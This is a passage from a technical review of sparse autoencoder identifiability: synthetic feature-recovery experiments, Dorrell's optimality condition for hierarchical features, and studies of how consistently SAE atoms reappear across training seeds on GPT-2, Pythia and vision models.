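The uniqueness theorems describe what an ideal learner could infer, while synthetic tests, in which researchers know the true features, show what training finds in practice. If an SAE's atoms don't match those features, several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, a wrong dictionary may have the lowest training loss, or training may have failed to find the right dictionary.

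### 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 feature directions at random from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. On each input, every feature was active independently with its own fixed probability, and its coefficient came from a log-normal distribution, with values that were positive and mostly near 1. The activation was the sum of the active features, without added noise. About 20 features were active per input on average. The SAEs had the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct target L0, 20. This gave them 32 latents per dimension, as in the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, whereas earlier synthetic tests typically used about two.

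Each true feature's score was its highest cosine similarity with any atom. Among 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the nearest one to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so a match above 0.8 would essentially never happen by chance.

In the first experiment, all features were equally common. TopK matched 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but matched almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had an atom above 0.8 for only 3 of them. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

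In the second experiment, the probabilities had a long tail, from about 1 in 16 inputs for the most common features to 1 in 300,000 for the rarest. All four architectures explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK matched 43 per cent of the features and the others matched 7 to 9 per cent, almost all common. Matryoshka matched a few more moderately common features and missed some of the most common ones.

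### What TopK's success implies

TopK's result suggests that the equal-frequency data determined the dictionary. Hillar and Sommer's theorem supports this, at least for unlimited data. It requires a spark above 40 when codes have 20 active features, and the spark here is 101 because any 100 of these random features are linearly independent. If the data did determine the dictionary, the other SAEs failed because of how they estimated it.

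In their discussion, Korznikov and colleagues explain the gap between reconstruction and matching differently. They say classical theory predicts it, because dictionary learning is NP-hard and is not identifiable under weak conditions. But non-identifiability does not explain this experiment well, since TopK found nearly every feature in data from the same source. They also suggest that TopK's hard limit on each input leaves less room for alternative representations. With an ideal encoder, however, the true dictionary would suit BatchTopK better than TopK. About 44 per cent of inputs have more than 20 active features. TopK cannot represent those inputs exactly, but BatchTopK can, because its limit of 20 is an average across inputs.

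The estimation reading is weakest for Matryoshka, because its loss includes the errors of groups of latents too small to represent all 3,200 features, so the true dictionary need not minimise that loss. Starting BatchTopK's training from TopK's finished weights would test the reading directly. If the loss there were lower than at BatchTopK's own solution, ordinary training would have stopped too early or in a poor local minimum. If it were higher, BatchTopK's selection rule, combined with a simple encoder, would favour a different dictionary.

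The experiment shows that an autoencoder can explain 67 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would accept for a language model, while missing nearly every feature. It does not show that the wrong atoms can produce an almost perfect reconstruction. These data contain no noise, so the true dictionary with the right codes would explain all of the variance, far more than 67 per cent.

TopK had no such advantage on Gemma's activations, where versions with frozen random parts scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artifact of the simple synthetic setting. They may be right, but the Gemma scores do not measure matches with known features, so we cannot tell from them whether TopK's atoms were any better there.

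### Weak encoders

A simple encoder can choose the wrong latents even when the atoms are right. In the previous section's calculation for a random dictionary of Gemma's size, each latent was scored by its atom's inner product with the activation, and about 45 of the 160 highest-scoring latents were wrong. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, if all active coefficients are 1, overlaps between features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45 to each score, and about 13 of the 20 highest-scoring latents would be wrong. Choosing the right latents is therefore harder in this test than in the real case, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

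Unless its trained encoder did much better than this, TopK learned the right atoms while often activating the wrong latents. This is possible if the mistakes are spread thinly enough over thousands of latents that they don't shift any atom in a consistent direction.

An encoder's amortisation gap is the distance between the codes it returns and the best codes for the same dictionary. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have this gap when there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active together. Part of the reason is that the activation compresses the features into fewer dimensions before they reach the encoder, and no linear map can undo that. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap closes only if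 the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that poor inference and optimisation may explain why SAEs return varying features despite uniqueness theorems.

Nelson and colleagues tested a stronger encoder on synthetic data. They generated 768-dimensional activations from 4,096 random unit vectors, with 40 active at a time and positive or negative coefficients. They then trained several SAEs of the same size as the true dictionary, each with a different random seed. For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms and averaged the absolute cosines between matched atoms. They also measured code overlap, the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

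| SAE | Mean squared error | Agreement of atoms | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Also regularised towards near-perpendicular atoms | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Also a five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The five-step encoder repeatedly corrects its code using a learned matrix of interactions between latents. Agreement rises from about 0.61 in the first row to 0.999 in the last, but most of that rise comes from allowing negative coefficients. The data contain each feature with both signs, so an SAE limited to positive coefficients would need 8,192 latents to cover them and has only 4,096. The better encoder mainly improves the codes. Nelson and colleagues confirmed this by applying orthogonal matching pursuit to the dictionaries in the second row. Code overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914 with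 no change to the atoms, so the dictionaries were already good enough and the ordinary encoder had kept the overlap low.

These figures measure agreement between runs, not matches with the 4,096 generating vectors, but runs with an error of 0.001 and the correct number of atoms and active latents are unlikely to share a wrong answer. When Nelson and colleagues drew the generating vectors from clusters, so that some were close together, the same model reached an agreement of only 0.932. On activations from Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder reduced the error but also the agreement, so a better encoder alone does not make runs agree there.

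### Rare features

In the long-tailed experiment, many features are active too rarely to affect squared error much, a difficulty that a perfect encoder would not fully remove. The most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. If TopK matched roughly that 43 per cent, the features it missed contribute only about 0.3 of the 20 active on an average input. The three other architectures failed more seriously because they missed features that supply a large part of the data, even though all four explained about the same variance.

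Rarity also makes the encoder's errors worse. With the simple scoring rule above and one cut-off for all latents, a latent activates on about 0.4 per cent of inputs where its feature is absent. The median feature in the long-tailed data is present on only 0.04 per cent of inputs, and its latent detects it on about a third of those. The latent would therefore have about 27 false activations for every correct one, and training would adjust its atom mostly on inputs where the feature is absent. A bias that raises the cut-off for that latent would prevent most of the false activations, but the latent would also miss the feature more often.

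### Hierarchy and correlation in SynthSAEBench

In a language model, features are unlikely to be independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger generator that includes some of the likely dependencies. It has 16,384 nearly perpendicular features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on an average input. Each activation takes several steps:

1. The generator draws one normal variable per feature, with weak correlations among them, and switches on each feature whose variable exceeds a threshold. The thresholds give the features unequal frequencies, from 40 per cent of inputs down to 0.05 per cent.
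2. It gives each active feature a magnitude, on average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees with three levels below the root. A child stays on only if its parent is on, and at most one child of the same parent can be on.
4. It scales each child's magnitude by its parent's and adds up the active features and a constant bias.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of true features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. They paired atoms with features one to one and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects).

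Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite reconstructing poorly, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were close to each other. Logistic regression, given labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on the same activations, so these features can be read from the activations even though SAEs don't fully find them. A JumpReLU latent, like a logistic classifier, compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. An ordinary encoder could therefore have detected these features about as well as the classifiers did, which limits how much of the gap the encoder's form can explain.

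The matching pursuit SAE explained the most variance of all the architectures but matched the true features poorly, despite its more powerful encoder. This encoder picks the atom with the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, the SAE's explained variance rose while its matches got worse. They conclude that it was using chance overlaps to reduce the reconstruction error.

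This seems to contradict Nelson and colleagues' success with a stronger encoder, but the two tests used different ratios of latents to features. Nelson and colleagues' SAEs had as many latents as there were features, so they could contain the true dictionary and reconstruct everything with it. An SAE with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features cannot contain the true dictionary, and a flexible encoder can use whatever atoms happen to overlap with the features that have no latent.

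Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench and averaged each true feature's cosine with its nearest atom:

| SAE | Explained variance, L0 20 | Mean cosine, L0 20 | Explained variance, L0 100 | Mean cosine, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
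| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again leads, which suggests that its earlier success was not only an artifact of independent, equally common features. Matryoshka ranks last here, although it ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison. The two groups used different training settings and measures. For instance, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave Matryoshka a special loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, and they did not test plain TopK. An architecture's rank on data with known features evidently depends a good deal on such choices.

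### The wrong number of active latents

Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment used the correct L0, so a wrong L0 cannot explain those failures, but nobody knows the right value for a language model. Setting it too low can favour atoms that mix features. Suppose that two perpendicular features each occur alone on 40 per cent of inputs and together on the remaining 20 per cent, always with coefficient 1. If an SAE with two latents may use only one per input, the true atoms leave an average squared error of 0.2. Turning one atom 22.5 degrees towards the other reduces the error to 0.117, the lowest possible.

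If the SAE is allowed to use both latents, the true atoms give no error, but they are no longer the only solution. Atoms at −10 and 100 degrees also reconstruct every input exactly with positive coefficients, because all the inputs lie between them. When the limit is too loose, the training objective favors the true atoms less strongly.

On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, and that no L0 between 15 and 45 gave near-perfect detection. At an L0 of 15, many Matryoshka latents almost never fired, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret as a sign of poor local minima. Korznikov and colleagues found that every architecture had a higher mean cosine at an L0 of 100 than at 20, although the true L0 is 34. By this measure, setting L0 too high may damage the atoms less than setting it too low.

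### An objective whose optimum is not the truth

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* defines full recovery as the case in which the dictionary that minimises the loss contains the true features. Hierarchical data can fail this test before any training takes place. Dorrell derives a condition that every local optimum must meet, for an ideal encoder, non-negative codes and an L1 penalty. Rescale each latent's activity to

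$$\tilde z_l = \frac{z_l}{\mathbb{E}[z_l]} - 1,$$

which is −1 whenever the latent is off. Then for each latent $j$ with unit-length atom $d_j$,

$$-\left(d_j^\top d_1, \dots, d_j^\top d_m\right) \in \operatorname{conv}\{\tilde z(x) : z_j(x) = 0\}.$$

Some weighted average of the rescaled codes for the inputs on which latent $j$ is off must equal the vector of negated cosines between $d_j$ and each atom. Otherwise, a small change to the code lowers the loss.

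Dorrell's example has one feature for dogs and another for labradors. Let the dog direction be $(1,0)$ and the labrador direction $(0,1)$. Suppose that 80 per cent of inputs contain no dog, 10 per cent contain a labrador and sit at $(1,1)$, and 10 per cent contain another breed and sit at $(1,0)$. The generating code has one latent per feature, and both are on for labradors. When the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the only rescaled code available is $(-1,-1)$. Because the atoms are perpendicular, the condition requires $(-1,0)$, so it fails and the true code is not even a local optimum.

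A better code uses the atom $(1,0)$ for other breeds and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ for labradors. Both codes reconstruct every input exactly, but the new one lowers the average L1 norm from 0.3 to 0.241, because the norm for a labrador falls from 2 to 1.41. The new code also meets Dorrell's condition. When the first latent is off, the available rescaled codes are $(-1,-1)$ and, for labradors, $(-1,9)$, and the required $(-1,-0.71)$ lies between them. The same check works for the second latent.

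Researchers call such results splitting when narrower latents replace a broad one, and absorption when the broad latent remains but does not fire where a narrower one does. Dorrell cites an example of absorption in which a latent for words starting with S does not fire on "short". In the dog example, the atom $(1,0)$ matches the dog direction perfectly, but its latent misses half the dogs. The labrador atom has a cosine of only 0.71 with the labrador direction, so that feature would count as missed at a threshold of 0.8. The dog feature is still fully recoverable, since its value is $z_1 + z_2/\sqrt2$ on every input, but no single latent represents it.

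Independent features cause no such conflict. While one is off, the others still take every combination of values, and the condition holds for any set of directions as long as each feature is off at least half the time. The true code in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments therefore meets this condition, which again suggests that estimation is the problem. By contrast, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that the 4,096 most common features in SynthSAEBench all belong to the trees, and 3,968 of them fire only when a parent does. An SAE that minimised Dorrell's loss perfectly would not return these features as the generator defines them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the imperfect matches to SAE architectures and training, because the features are linear by construction, but some of the mismatch comes from the objective.

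A dictionary that is too small causes a separate distortion. With only one latent for the dog data, no bias and a negligible penalty, the atom with the lowest squared error points 32 degrees away from the dog direction, towards labradors, because it must also reconstruct what the missing latent would have captured. The small groups in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be distorted in the same way, but they also have to represent labradors before the narrower latents are available, which makes the broad latent less likely to be inactive on labradors.

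Dorrell's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and real encoders are not ideal. Even so, on text like its training data, an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, satisfied the pairwise version of the condition for all 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents. As the objective predicts, there were no hierarchical pairs, in which one latent fires only when the other does. When Dorrell ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia or on code, some pairs violated the condition, and these tended to be hierarchical.

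## What changes when the same autoencoder is trained again

Nobody knows a language model's true features, but several research groups have tested run-to-run identifiability on real models by training the same SAE from different random seeds.

### Matching two dictionaries

In most of these studies, the runs see the same activations in the same order and differ only in their random initial weights. Latents have no natural order, so researchers must pair up the atoms before comparing them. The simplest rule pairs each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, by cosine similarity, and lets several atoms share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two atoms in the first run, $a$ and $b$, have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with atom $c$ in the second run, and 0.6 and 0.1 with atom $d$. The nearest-neighbour rule pairs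 both with $c$. The Hungarian algorithm pairs $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$, for a total of 1.4, even though $a$ is closer to $c$.

The choice between the two rules rarely matters in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that they select nearly the same matched atoms, with an overlap of 0.978.

Chance alone produces some similarity, and how much depends on the size of the space. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a given direction has a cosine of about 0.14 with its nearest neighbour among 16,384 random atoms, so hardly any pair would pass the usual threshold of 0.7. The cosine is about 0.27 for 512 random atoms in 128 dimensions and, ignoring the sign, about 0.68 for 16 atoms in 8 dimensions. An average similarity is therefore hard to interpret without the average for random dictionaries of the same shape.

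*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with such a baseline. In some low-compute runs, the reconstruction error seemed to have converged, which would suggest that training was finished, but the similarity between the runs' atoms was still within 1.5 per cent of the baseline.

A high score can mislead too, because runs with the same bias can learn the same wrong atom, such as the mixed labrador atom in the previous section's dog example. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, normally returns the same directions each time it is run on the same data, even if they don't match the features that produced the data.

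Shared initial weights can have a similar effect. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why earlier work succeeded in matching atoms between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

### Why the published figures differ

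Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between the two SAEs, once by their atoms and once by their encoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. 42 per cent of the latents were shared, compared with 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

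Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear themes. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its alignment with its partner in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose attribute the unmatched latents to the many local optima of the training loss. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations but should not be taken for a universal list of features.

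Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared SAEs of different sizes. They trained "meta-SAEs" on the atoms of other SAEs and found that a large SAE's latents often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. By stitching SAEs together, they also showed that SAEs are incomplete.

Retraining with new seeds would not reveal this problem. In the dog example, well-trained SAEs of the same size would agree perfectly, even though the single atom of a one-latent SAE matches neither atom of a two-latent SAE.

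Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Position*, they argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a standard test of SAEs, and that good architecture and training can make runs consistent. They measure consistency by matching features one-to-one between runs and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs. TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations scored about 0.80.

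Another test of the measure used synthetic data with 16 true atoms in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. TopK's atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, against 0.63 for a standard SAE, and agreement between runs closely tracked similarity to the true atoms. By a rough calculation, though, random atoms would score about 0.6 in such a small space, so the standard SAE may have done no better than chance.

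Later studies have found both high and low rates of recurrence. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 64 per cent of atoms recurred in two further runs on Pythia-70M. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found that less than 2 per cent of latents were shared on the same layer of the same model, though they used a stricter rule for counting a latent as shared.

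| Study | SAEs | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Same partner by atom and encoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Same rule | 42% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 latents | Nearly the same rule | under 2% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents | Atom cosine at least 0.7 in both other runs | 64% |
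| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Atom cosine at least 0.7 in one other run | about 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Language-model activations | Average cosine of matched atoms | about 0.80 |

Part of the spread comes from the measures. If every pair has a cosine of 0.80, the average is 0.80 and all the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. If three quarters of the pairs are identical and the rest have a cosine of 0.2, the average is still 0.80, but only 75 per cent pass. Requiring the encoder directions to match as well lowers the count further. The measures do not explain all of the spread, because fewer than 10 per cent of Jedryszek and Crook's latents had a match above 0.7 even when only their atoms were compared.

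Training length probably accounts for more. Of the atoms that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, 15 per cent were stable after 50 million tokens of training and 76 per cent after a billion. But more training does not remove the problem entirely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, the share of atoms that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8 per cent.

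Stability also depends on the number of active latents, $k$. In Lim and colleagues' TopK autoencoders, 64 per cent of latents were stable with $k=64$, 56 per cent with $k=128$ and 3 per cent with $k=256$. Most latents with $k=256$ fired too rarely to analyse, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable.

The ranking of architectures by consistency varies between studies. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81 per cent of a ReLU SAE's atoms reappeared in nearly every run, against 52 per cent for TopK at about the same L0. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 0.833 against 0.892. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more consistent, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent in a synthetic test.

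A larger dictionary usually lowers agreement between training runs. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of atoms that almost never reappeared rose from 6 per cent with 16,384 latents to 47 per cent with 65,536. At layer 4 of GPT-2, however, the share fell from 22 to 9 per cent.

Jedryszek and Crook raised agreement by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Strictly shared latents rose to about 35 per cent of those still in use, but the penalty had switched off about 90 per cent of the dictionary. They suspect that an SAE with 1,500 latents would have learned much the same atoms without the penalty.

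### Stable and unstable atoms in 96 runs

Comparing two runs cannot distinguish an atom that reappears every time from one that reappears half the time. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents and $k=64$, and was trained on a billion tokens. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The count divided by 95 is the atom's reappearance rate.

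The average rate was about 0.75, so we should expect about three quarters of the atoms to be matched in one further run. An atom counted as stable if its rate was at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 runs) and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (at most 4 runs). About half the atoms were stable (45 and 52 per cent in two tables), and 8 to 10 per cent were unstable.

The autoencoder's reconstruction depended mostly on the stable latents. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off $N$ stable latents, the explained variance fell a good deal, but switching off $4N$ unstable ones barely lowered it. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens against 0.44 per cent for stable ones, but the unstable group was four times as large and so had about 1.6 times as many firings in total. Switching off the stable latents also did more harm to the language model's next-token predictions when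 these were computed from the altered reconstruction.

We would expect roughly this asymmetry from the training loss, because the data constrain an atom only to the extent that moving it makes the reconstruction worse. An atom that contributes little to the reconstruction can settle in many places with almost no increase in the loss, though it may still be important to the network.

Unstable latents also tend to respond to the surface form of words, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatically written descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones.

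As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Stable atoms almost disappeared, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. The stability on the real model therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned, not just on using the same SAE design and training text. The control rules out this kind of shared bias, but not the kind in the dog example, where real structure in the data leads every run to the same mixed atom.

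### The same subspace with different atoms

When an atom fails to reappear, the next run may have missed the part of the activations that the atom described, or it may have described that part with other atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence of the second possibility in the geometry of the unstable atoms. They first measured effective rank, a smooth count of the dimensions that a set of atoms occupies. In sets of equal size, unstable atoms occupied about 59 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and stable atoms about 80 per cent.

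They then tested whether different runs use the same dimensions. Let $X_s$ be a matrix whose columns are the unstable atoms of run $s$, and let $P_a(r)$ project onto the $r$ most important directions among the unstable atoms of another run $a$. The quantity

$$\frac{\lVert P_a(r)\,X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}$$

is the share of run $s$'s unstable atoms, by squared length, that lies in run $a$'s subspace. It was almost as high as when they used run $s$'s own leading directions. A linear classifier trained to pick out unstable atoms in one run also worked nearly as well on another. Although the individual atoms do not reproduce, the region that contains them does.

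However, that region is large, with an effective rank between 450 and 500, so finding it again narrows down the atoms only a little. Some of the overlap may also arise because the activations vary more in some directions than in others, which could pull any fitted atoms towards the same dimensions. Random atoms sampled with the activations' covariance would show how much overlap to expect from this alone.

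Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model with 100 features in 32 dimensions to test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability. Eighty features point in general directions, and the other 20 all lie in a single plane. Each activation is the sum of eight features, each with a coefficient of 1. TopK SAEs trained from several seeds found the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run. The atoms they learned for the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25 and matched the true atoms poorly. These learned atoms still occupied fewer dimensions than the rest, and their subspaces were clearly more similar between runs than random subspaces.

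The plane may be difficult because the true dictionary fails the spark condition. Its spark is only 3, while unique codes with eight active atoms require a spark above 16.

The data still contained enough information to find the atoms. If the eight features are drawn at random, about a third of the inputs include exactly one feature from the plane, and since its coefficient is 1, it contributes the true atom itself. Gerasimov and colleagues used this by selecting inputs on which an SAE activated just one unstable latent, subtracting what the other latents explained, and clustering the remainders. The cluster centres were much closer to the true atoms than the SAE's atoms were. The method requires knowing how many atoms lie in the plane, so it is only a diagnostic, but it shows that the failure was partly one of estimation.

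Different choices of basis within the plane also cannot fully explain the reappearance rate of 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. If each run placed 20 atoms in random directions in the plane, the chance that a given atom had no atom from another run within that angle would be about 0.3 per cent, so nearly every atom would count as reappearing. The observed rate means that many of the learned atoms pointed partly out of the plane, or that the SAEs placed very few atoms in it.

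The explanation works better in a larger subspace like the one in GPT-2. If about 1,300 atoms pointed in random directions in 450 dimensions, the cosine between nearest neighbours would be only about 0.16, so two runs could cover the same subspace and share almost no atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues use the model to demonstrate one possible mechanism and do not claim that it produces every unstable atom.

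### Codes and effects

Even when atoms match, the latents may fire on different inputs, as the theorem on stable dictionaries with unstable codes allows. Nelson and colleagues measured this for TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. The matched atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, far above the chance level of about 0.14, but the code overlap was only 0.40. This means that two runs typically shared about 23 of the 40 latents active on each input.

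On synthetic data, orthogonal matching pursuit raised the overlap substantially without changing the atoms. On Pythia-160M it gave an overlap of 0.35, slightly lower than with the SAE's own encoder, so the simple encoder is probably not the main cause of the disagreement there. Allowing negative coefficients raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40 latents shared.

These averages include atoms with poor matches. Lim and colleagues looked only at stable atoms and correlated the activity of each latent with that of its match. The median correlation was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation close to zero. On Pythia-70M, an atom that reappeared in every run usually belonged to a latent that was active on similar inputs each time. Atoms with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected these atoms to be the least stable,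 because training could settle on any of many similar directions in a crowded part of the dictionary.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether matched latents also have the same effect on a network. Li used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each pair, Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, then did the same with its match from another run to get $\delta'$. The pair passed if

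$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert\delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25,$$

with the sums taken over a set of test images. The share of pairs that passed was 12 per cent at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. When the second SAE had a random, frozen decoder, none of 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three settings.

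At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose atoms and encoder directions both had cosines above 0.7 still failed. A formula in Li's paper helps to explain this. At the layer where the removal takes place, the relative error between the two contributions is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activities across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Even with the most favourable $r$, the error is at least $1-(c\rho)^2$, so it can fall to 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. A pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 0.51 even if their latents fire identically. The usual threshold is loose enough to match latents that contribute quite different vectors.

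Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. If the second run had just split the same contribution among several atoms, this should have made many failed pairs pass, but it hardly helped. At layer 6 of DINOv2, passes rose from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. This limits what we can infer from reproducible subspaces, because two sets of atoms can span the same dimensions without either code providing a simple way to reconstruct what a latent in the other does. Li's SAEs were ReLU models trained on 4,000 images, so the result may not carry over to language models.

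An SAE's overall performance can vary much less between training runs than its individual latents do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. With BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, those trained on less data came close to the reference on reconstruction and on predicting concepts from a single latent. But only 2 per cent of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million.

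A weaker measure, the share of latents whose encoder direction and atom are matched to the same partner, was already 67 per cent after 5 million tokens. That figure may be too high, because the runs probably started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, taken from a ReLU SAE, the latent has the same index in both runs, which is very unlikely to happen by chance among more than 16,000 latents.

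Whether individual latents keep their function when the atoms change is less certain. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on small networks that solve physics equations. The average cosine between matched atoms from different SAE seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, not far above the chance level of about 0.27 for a dictionary of that shape. They argue that the atoms' effects are still stable, because removing an atom that follows a physical quantity changes the solution in a similarly small region each time. But their evidence comes from retraining the physics networks, so it does not show what happens when only the SAE is retrained. There is reason for caution here, because in the null-calibrated study longer training improved the agreement between atoms while results on checks of the latents' activity and function lagged behind.

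Gerasimov and colleagues also deliberately changed the stability of a dictionary. They pooled the atoms of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 atoms with the highest reappearance rates. After brief tuning, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Its score for predicting a concept from one latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its average score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Its scores fell slightly on two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

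## How random dictionaries are built, and why they reconstruct activations

An SAE's overall scores can stay high even when many of its atoms change from run to run, which raises the question of how much an SAE gains from learning its atoms. Korznikov and colleagues investigated this by training SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random initial values.

### Three ways to freeze part of an SAE

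An ordinary SAE starts at random too. In the recipe of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), each atom begins as a unit vector in a uniformly random direction, and each encoder direction begins parallel to its atom. Training then changes both. The three baselines restrict what training can change:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the atoms keep their random starting directions. The encoder learns as usual.
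- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the atoms can move, but only until their cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8, which is a turn of about 37 degrees. After each training step, any atom that has gone further returns to this limit. The encoder again learns as usual.
- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder directions keep their random values. Only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents switch on can learn.

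A Soft-Frozen atom that has moved as far as its constraint allows has the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is its random start and training can set $u$ to any unit vector perpendicular to $r$.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions in two ways. Uniform directions are equally likely to point anywhere. For covariance-matched directions, they estimated the activations' covariance from 100,000 tokens, sampled Gaussian vectors with that covariance and scaled them to unit length. These vectors tend to point along the directions in which the activations vary most. In their main comparisons, they used the method that worked better for each baseline, which was covariance matching for the Frozen Decoder and uniform directions for the other two.

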